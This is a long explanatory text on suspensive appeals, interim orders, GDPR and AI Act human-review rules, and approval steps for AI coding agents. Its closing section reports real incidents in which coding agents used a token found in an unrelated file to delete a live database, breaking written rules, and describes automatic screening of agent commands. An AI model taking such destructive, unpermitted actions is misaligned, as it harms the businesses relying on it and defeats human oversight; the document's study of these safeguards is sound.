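European human rights law requires that appeals automatically suspend some expulsions, even in countries where, as in France, appeals do not normally suspend government decisions. The rule comes from Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy for violations of the Convention.

In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), police in Ghent invited Slovak Roma families to the station, supposedly to complete their asylum files, and then detained them there. Belgium flew them to Slovakia a few days later. The families could have made an extremely urgent application to Belgium's highest administrative court, but this would not have suspended their removal. The government replied that in practice officials waited for the court's answer. The European Court of Human Rights considered this insufficient because nothing obliged them to wait.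 A court might also refuse an urgent application and later find the expulsion unlawful.

The Court stated the rule more firmly in *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the case of an Eritrean photographer refused entry at a Paris airport. If someone has substantial grounds to fear torture or inhuman treatment after removal, their appeal must suspend the removal automatically. A judge's power to order a suspension is not enough. France changed its law that year to give asylum seekers at the border 48 hours to file an appeal that suspends their removal.

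In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), the Court held that appeals based on family life, unlike appeals based on a fear of ill-treatment, need not suspend removal automatically. The applicant, a Brazilian who had lived in French Guiana since he was seven, was losing his home and family. He applied to a court at 3.11 one afternoon, and French officials put him on a plane to Brazil at four o'clock. The Court found that France had still violated the Convention, because he had no real chance to have an independent court examine his case before he left. France had defended its faster procedure by pointing to irregular migration and the risk of overloading the courts. The Court accepted that states may take such problems into account, but not that they may deny people that chance.

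The Court further limited the right to automatic suspension in *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016). People who complain that a state expelled them as a group, without examining their cases individually, have this right only if they also have an arguable claim that they would face death or ill-treatment.

In American law, an appeal against removal does not automatically suspend the removal in this way. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court instead required that people get enough notice to ask a judge to halt their removal. The government wanted to remove Venezuelan detainees in northern Texas under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 because it believed they belonged to a criminal gang. It gave them about 24 hours' notice and no information on how to object. On 19 April the Court temporarily barred the removals. On 16 May it extended the ban while the litigation continued and held that such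 notice "surely does not pass muster". The Court left a lower court to determine how much notice the detainees should get, and did not decide whether the government could use the 1798 law against them at all. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented.

The Court's view of how reversible a removal is had also changed. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009) it had reasoned that removal is not necessarily irreparable, because people who win their appeals can come back. Three years later the government admitted to the Court that it had not had the settled practice of bringing them back that it had described. In *A.A.R.P.* the justices pointed out that the government now said it could not return a man it had deported to a prison in El Salvador by mistake. (It did bring him back in June.)

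Notice and automatic suspension protect different people. A detainee given a week's notice may still fail to find a lawyer, or the judge may rule too late. Under the Strasbourg rule, filing the appeal is enough to suspend the decision. But this doesn't help someone who never receives the notice, as happened in Michigan.

### A formula for interim orders

Where suspension is not automatic, a judge has to decide quickly, usually before hearing all the evidence. Judge Richard Posner put the choice into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute about a contract to distribute surgical staplers. The judge should grant the interim order if

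P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where

- P is the probability that the person asking for the order (the plaintiff) will win the case in the end;
- Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff suffers if the judge refuses the order;
- Hd is the irreparable harm the other side (the defendant) suffers if the judge grants it.

The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Each side includes only harm that the final judgment cannot repair.

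Suppose an authority revokes a restaurant's licence, and the owner has a 30% chance of winning her lawsuit. If the restaurant closes in the meantime, she will lose 200,000 that she can never recover. If it stays open and the authority was right, the public will suffer harm worth 50,000. The expected harm from wrongly closing the restaurant is 0.3 × 200,000 = 60,000, and the expected harm from wrongly keeping it open is 0.7 × 50,000 = 35,000, so the judge should let it stay open although the owner will probably lose. With these harms, any chance of winning above 50,000 / 250,000, or 20%, would be enough. But if the owner could later recover 150,000 in damages, her irreparable harm would be only 50,000. The expected harm from wrongly closing the restaurant would then fall to 15,000, and the judge should refuse to suspend the revocation.

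Posner's formula includes the harm from delay only when the decision was right, because delaying a decision that should never take effect does no harm. The earlier condition for a worthwhile hold includes the harm from delay for every decision.

Judge Luther Swygert dissented in *American Hospital Supply*, partly because he thought the formula would make judgements that nobody can put into numbers look precise. Posner regarded it as a summary of what judges already did. The formula is most useful for showing which facts would change the answer. In the restaurant example, the judge does not need to know whether the owner's chance of winning is 30% or 40%, but does need to know whether the owner could recover damages.

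Current American doctrine is stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that they are likely to succeed, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, however strong the rest of the case. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether very serious harm can still make up for a weaker chance of winning. The restaurant owner with a 30% chance would fail in a court that takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, although the formula favours her. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A plaintiff who stops an unlawful automated decision may therefore stop it only for themselves, unless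 they sue on behalf of a class, as the detainees in *A.A.R.P.* did.

Germany's Constitutional Court does not weigh a complaint's chance of success when it decides whether to issue an interim order, unless the complaint is clearly hopeless or inadmissible. It compares the harm if it refuses the order and the complaint later succeeds with the harm if it grants the order and the complaint later fails (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2022). This amounts to setting P at one half, so that only the two harms matter. That makes sense for a court that has to act before it has studied a difficult constitutional question, but it treats a complaint with a 10% chance of success like one with a 90% chance. According to the Court's *Preliminary injunctions*, an interim order lapses after six months, though it may be renewed.

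### Does automatic suspension reward delay?

Filing an objection costs little, so even someone with a hopeless case has a strong reason to file one to delay the decision. By Posner's formula, if only one objection in ten succeeds, automatic suspension does more good than harm only if wrongly carrying out a decision is on average more than nine times as harmful as wrongly delaying it. That could easily be true of demolishing a house, because the owner cannot get it back, whereas leaving an illegal building standing for a few more months usually does little damage.

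Taxes are probably a justified exception to the rule that an appeal suspends a decision, because the state can refund a wrongly collected tax and would be in trouble if everyone could postpone payment by objecting. The authority should still suspend collection if it has serious doubts that the demand is lawful, or if paying would cause unreasonable hardship that no greater public interest justifies. The exception for urgent police orders is also easy to defend, because an order to leave a burning building is useless if an appeal can delay it.

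The statutory exceptions are harder to justify as a group. A job seeker who loses the basic benefit is no better able to wait than the claimants in *Goldberg* were. The exceptions for third-party lawsuits benefit investors and builders, while a neighbour who sues may find the building finished before the court decides.

Immediate execution has a different weakness, which is that the authority that made the decision also decides whether it can wait. This is less dangerous because the authority must give written reasons and the person affected can go to court, but that person then has to find a lawyer and act quickly. In effect, the authority can replace the German default with the French one whenever it can defend the urgency. That may be acceptable for a single expulsion or medical licence. But if software issued thousands of decisions and the authority ordered immediate execution of them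 all, thousands of people would have to go to court separately to restore a suspension that the law was supposed to give them automatically.

German law also limits how long a losing party can delay a decision. Under section 80b, if a court dismisses the lawsuit, the suspension ends three months after the deadline for giving reasons for an appeal. That deadline is usually two months after the judgment arrives, so even a hopeless lawsuit can delay the decision for about five months after that. The appeal court can also extend the suspension.

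Under section 80c, a judge who decides by weighing the consequences should normally suspend only those parts of a large infrastructure project that would otherwise cause irreversible harm. For example, the judge could stop a company from felling an old forest but let it continue surveying the route. The judge may also overlook a defect in the permit if the authority will obviously correct it soon, and should then set a deadline. This approach reduces delay while still protecting against irreversible harm, but it depends on judges recognising in advance which steps cannot be undone.

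## Human review and human oversight in European and British law

When a German authority revokes a licence, the holder's objection usually suspends the decision, whether a person or a computer made it. That rule does not apply to banks, because they are not authorities, so someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's computer has to rely on data protection law. Since 2018, that law has given people in the European Union a right to have a human look at certain automated decisions, but using the right does not suspend the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives powers to the people who supervise a system rather than to the people it affects, and in one situation it forbids anyone to act on a result until two people have checked it.

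### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*). Rejecting a loan or job application would normally count, but choosing which advertisement someone sees normally would not.

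There are three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Someone whose benefits are calculated by a computer may therefore have a weaker right to human intervention than someone applying for a credit card. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

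Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities rejected this in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), which say that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had cut off several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had.

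### Why a credit score can be a decision

A German bank refused a woman a loan after it received her score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how scoring works, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because it only supplied a number and the bank decided whether to lend.

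In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to give the applicant an explanation it did not have, and the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

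The ruling also settled an older dispute over how to read Article 22 of the GDPR. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) described two readings. If the provision is only a right, a company may automate its decisions and wait to see who objects. If it is a prohibition, the company may not automate them unless an exception applies. The Court called it a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. So when no exception applies, a person must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect, which amounts to prior approval.

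"Draws strongly" is a vague test. As with the Spanish police and their risk system, a high rate of agreement with the scores does not show whether a loan officer is checking them. Finding out would require looking at what the officer did when the scores were wrong.

In February 2025 the Court made it easier to contest an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Without such an explanation, she could ask a human to reconsider but would not know what to tell them.

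### What happens while the person waits

Asking for human intervention does not suspend the decision. Article 22 does not oblige a company to restore an account or keep a loan offer open until someone has reviewed the case. The company must normally tell the person within a month what it has done about the request, and it can take two months longer if the request is complex. Someone who complains on 1 June that software has wrongly closed her account may therefore wait until 1 September for an answer, with the account closed throughout. She can ask a court for an interim order, but she would need a lawyer and a good argument, as in any other dispute.

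Article 18 is the closest thing to a hold in the GDPR. A person who disputes the accuracy of data can require the company to restrict its use while the company checks it. If a credit agency wrongly lists an unpaid debt, a loan applicant can dispute the entry, and the agency must generally stop using it until the check is complete. This may protect her next loan application, but it does not reopen one the bank has already rejected. Exceptions to the restriction include legal claims and important public interests.

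Holding a refusal would do little good, since suspending the rejection of a loan does not produce a loan. A hold would matter much more when a company takes away something the person already has, such as a bank account or a job. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, addresses one such case by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. A driver in the position of the Uber drivers would then have a human decision before losing the account, rather than only a right to ask for one afterwards.

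### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

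Article 22A covers significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". A company may now take most of these without showing that one of the three European exceptions applies. An online lender, for example, need not argue that it had to automate its decisions to offer contracts. Article 22B still restricts decisions that use sensitive data. For these, the company needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract that requires the decision or a law that requires or authorises it. The article also bans fully automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data that covers purposes such as preventing crime.

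Article 22C requires the company to inform people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards are close to the European rights, but they also cover decisions that a law authorises. The two systems therefore differ mostly in when a company may automate a decision. Neither requires the company to wait for human intervention before the decision takes effect.

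A British minister could change that without a new Act of Parliament. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State add safeguards and specify "how and when" companies must provide them, so regulations could probably require a company to keep an account open until a reviewer had finished. The Secretary of State can also specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, which could also weaken the protection. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations.

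The Act treats the police more leniently. They may withhold the safeguards if, for instance, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Unusually, this review happens whether or not anyone asks for it, so it protects people who never learn about the decision. However, it comes after the decision has taken effect. For the intelligence services, it is enough that an official had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, apparently even if the official never looked at the case.

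### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is also revising Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on artificial intelligence became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still a proposal, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

The Commission wanted to replace the right with a permission to make decisions based solely on automated processing, but only in the same three situations as before. Read literally, both versions allow the same decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, nevertheless objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. That could matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data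 protection authorities also thought the changes needed clarification.

A second amendment, on the meaning of "necessary" in the exception for contracts, would have had more practical effect. If a bank employee could assess a loan application, automating the assessment is arguably not necessary. Under the Commission's text, it would not have mattered whether a human could have made the decision.

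The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, rejected the new structure but partly accepted the point about necessity. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, proposed keeping the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the clarification about contracts to recital 38, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law. Under that recital, the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent a company from automating it, but a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

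Recitals guide judges but do not bind them. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, thought the clarification was the most useful part of the Commission's proposal for Article 22 and regretted its removal from the binding text. He also noted that the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit, would write guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. The companies' gain would therefore depend on regulators who, in his view, read exemptions narrowly. The May draft kept the right to human intervention and did not add a hold.

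The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February. The two sides must then negotiate a common text with the Commission, so Article 22 could still change.

### The power to override and stop an AI system

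The AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
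2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These powers allow the overseer to intervene but do not require anyone to wait before acting. If the overseer of a hiring system does nothing, the employer can act on the system's ranking straight away. The person affected cannot press the stop button herself. An applicant who thinks the system has misread her CV has to persuade someone at the company to override it, and may not know who that is.

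Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the regulator, and stop using the system. This duty to suspend covers the whole system rather than a single decision, but it depends on the organisation itself recognising the danger. The Australian employment department, which took months to pause its unlawful payment cancellations, would have had much less room to delay under a rule like this.

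Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the AI part of the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, nine days before that deadline, and it entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and border control, according to the law firm COBALT. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using.

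### Two people must confirm a face match

Article 14(5) is the Act's only general rule requiring an organisation to wait for a human to check each result. It concerns remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their taking part. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone or comparing a traveller with her own passport, because these systems only check that someone is who she claims to be.

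Brøndby, a Danish football club, has used face recognition since 2019 to keep banned fans out of its stadium. At a club like this, the two-person rule would work as follows:

1. Alert. A camera at the gate compares each face with photographs of banned fans, and the software finds one man similar enough to a photograph. It records the time, the database and the image that produced the match.
2. First check. The operator compares the two pictures. If she thinks they show different men, the matter ends there.
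3. Second check. A trained colleague looks at the pictures and reaches his own verdict.
4. Action. If both confirm the match, a steward may stop the man. The system's log must identify both reviewers.

If no second reviewer is available, the man is let in. This default suits a football club, where the worst result is usually that one banned fan sees a match. It suits police less when they are looking for an armed suspect, who could be gone before a second officer reaches the screen. The Act therefore lets EU or national lawmakers remove the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

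That exception covers the uses where a mistake could do the most harm, including arrest and deportation. The police still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the basis of a match, so somebody has to look for other evidence. They also generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority to search for someone with live face recognition in public places, but that permission does not establish that the person matched is the suspect.

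Field trials by London's Metropolitan Police give an idea of how many errors a single human check catches. Fussey and Murray (2019) examined 42 alerts in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Officers rejected 16 alerts as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. If all the rejected alerts were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 errors, or 53%. Face recognition has become much more accurate since then, so there would now be fewer wrong alerts, but that does not mean officers catch a larger share of them.

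A second reviewer can help a great deal. If each reviewer has a catch rate of c and they make their mistakes independently, a wrong match gets through only if both miss it, so together they catch

1 − (1 − c)²

of the errors. With c = 0.53, that is 78%. Suppose that 20,000 people enter the stadium and the software wrongly flags one in 2,000 of them. One reviewer would let about five of the ten wrong alerts through, and two would let through about two. The second check also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer recognises 90% of the fans who really are banned, both recognise only 81%.

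The formula overstates the benefit if the reviewers make the same mistakes, and they often will. Both see the same blurred picture, and the software has searched the database for the most similar face, so even its wrong suggestions tend to look right. If the second reviewer also knows what the first one decided and agrees, the combined catch rate remains 53%. The Act requires separate verification, but a club could satisfy much of this with two colleagues at the same desk. According to the recitals, the operator can be one of the two reviewers, both can work for the same organisation, recording their verdicts in the log may be enough, and the rule should not cause unnecessary delay.

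Detroit police made this mistake when they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched an old driving licence photograph of him with a still from the shop's security video. An investigator then showed his photograph, along with five others, to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft, only watched the same video. Two people had linked Williams to the crime, but both relied on the same poor pictures, and the software had selected him because he resembled the thief. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

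### Whether reviewers catch errors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument against relying on human reviewers. Green examined 41 policies, including the GDPR, that restrict fully automated decisions or require some form of human judgement. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they both defer to algorithms and override them when they should not. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt a flawed system and lets them blame the employee overseeing it when it fails. He would require an agency to show evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and then to obtain approval through a democratic process before using them.

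The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested the kind of oversight that the AI Act relies on. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), it recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their decisions were less biased by gender, though still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

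An American experiment found the same with race. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. On their own or with a neutral AI, participants chose applicants of different races at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. The participants were not professional recruiters and were not filling real vacancies, which might have made them careless, but the European professionals were not noticeably better at resisting a biased system.

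Discrimination is hard to catch one case at a time. A recruiter who sees the AI prefer one qualified man to one qualified woman has no obvious reason to object, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. So these experiments are strong evidence against relying on reviewers of single cases to prevent bias. They are weaker evidence about reviewers who check facts, such as whether a man is the person in a photograph or whether a claimant earned what the computer recorded.

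The problem also arises with human advisers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Replacing the software with a human adviser would therefore not necessarily make the final decision-maker more critical.

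An accurate system may make its reviewers worse at catching errors, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who reviews decisions that are nearly always right is in a similar position. Under the condition for a worthwhile hold, the case for reviewing every decision then weakens, both because there are fewer errors and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

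### What makes a reviewer better

People who defend human oversight reply that these studies mostly test untrained people with no time, no extra information and no authority. Their best evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. In a later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues calculated that following the score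 alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

The hotline staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score did not reflect, which probably matters more than anything else. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to help when the human alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. As AI systems improve, a reviewer who has only the information the system used will have less to add, but one who telephones the claimant may still find errors in that information, such as a wrong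 address.

Training helps less reliably than the AI Act assumes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot whose weaknesses they had learned about. Half of the doctors received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases and followed some of it. They scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others.

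Long experience in the task itself seems to protect people better, though not completely. Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. All of them classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

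Practice with face recognition software does not ensure that people can check its results accurately. White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. It shows the user a list of similar faces, and the user decides whether one of them is the applicant. On adult faces, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners, who had much more training, did better by 20 percentage points. The "necessary competence" in Article 14(5) should therefore mean a measured ability to match faces, not just experience with the system.

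An independent second opinion also works. Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, averaged the ratings of several examiners who had judged the same pairs of faces separately. The averages were substantially more accurate than individual ratings. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners. Much of the benefit seems to come from combining judges who make different mistakes, so to get the most from the two-person rule, an organisation should at least hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

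A single reviewer may benefit in the same way from deciding before seeing the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar measures with 199 people. Participants using these measures followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. They also least liked the measures that helped them most. Reviewers with a queue of cases will probably look for a way around such a step, and their managers may welcome it.

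An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping in cases it knows to be wrong and measuring how many they catch. Airport scanners similarly add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag occasionally, and record whether the screener notices. This also means that screeners see weapons more often. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum catch rate, so a company can comply with much of European law on human review without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

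## Approval before an AI system acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, so it can edit files or delete a database. Like an official checking a benefit decision, the person supervising an agent must decide whether to allow an action. But the requests may come dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually in the middle of other work. Two leading developers of coding agents have published figures on how people handle these requests, and in 2026 both began to replace much of human approval with automatic screening.

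### How an approval step works

A model cannot run a command by itself. It produces the text of one, and other software determines what happens next. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes roughly this sequence:

1. Proposal. The model writes a command, such as one that deletes a folder.
2. Classification. Software outside the model checks whether the command stays within the "sandbox", a restricted area in which the agent may work freely. If it does, the software runs it immediately.
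3. Hold. Any other command waits.
4. Decision. The user sees the command and approves or refuses it. A second model can do this instead.
5. Outcome. The software runs an approved command. After a refusal by the second model, it tells the agent to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by another route.

An approval should cover only the command that the person saw. Suppose a user lets an agent delete a folder of temporary files, and the agent then proposes deleting the whole project. If the first approval covered "deleting folders", nobody would see the second command before it ran. When a Codex user overrules a refusal by the second model, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the second model may still refuse. But according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can also approve a type of action for the rest of the session. This saves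 time but gives up much of the protection.

Before software can ask for approval of a dangerous command, it has to recognise that the command is dangerous, which can be difficult. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval whenever a connected tool's action is labelled destructive, but this works only if the tool's maker added the label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic mode in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching are allowed, as are edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse later. Everything else goes to a separate model, which examines what a command would do. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, for example, this model examines the program too.

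### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The next day, the company's founder described what had happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was working on a test copy of the system when a login failed. To fix this, it set out to delete a "volume", a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token, which is a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the database in nine seconds, along with the backups Railway stored in the same volume.

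The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, as its employee Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

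Even a one-hour hold would probably have prevented all of this, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion that a customer ordered on its website, but it immediately carried out deletions that a program ordered through its API. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API on 13 April. In the forum thread Railway's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website.

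An approval prompt might not have helped. An agent can type "DELETE" into a confirmation box as easily as a person can, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. The request also identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, not as the live database, so a user who believed the agent was tidying up a test system might well have approved it.

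A backup stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to whatever had changed since the last copy. Railway kept separate disaster backups, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. A business with customers at the counter needs a backup that someone can restore quickly.

A token with narrower permissions would have been the simplest protection, because Railway would have rejected the request automatically, without anyone having to notice it. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

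PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, including one against destructive commands that the user had not asked for, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The model generated this list after the deletion, so the list is weak evidence of the cause.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week later, announced that deletions by programs would now also wait 48 hours. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier incident, in July 2025, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit responded similarly, by separating test data from live data, making it easier to restore earlier versions and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures still work when an agent fails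 to follow its instructions.

### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the Spanish police and their risk system, this rate does not show whether users check what they approve. Most requests are harmless, so careful users would approve most of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

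Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic screening blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers would have added little to the screening. They refused only 6 commands that the software allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the software alone.

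The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that does not stop to ask. But the gap is very large, and the fall from 17% to 5% happened among people in the same artificial setting, which suggests that the number of requests is a large part of the problem.

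Users seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something that matters. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, which shows that they read plans and respond to them. The figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch, since a user may reject a plan only because they want a different design.

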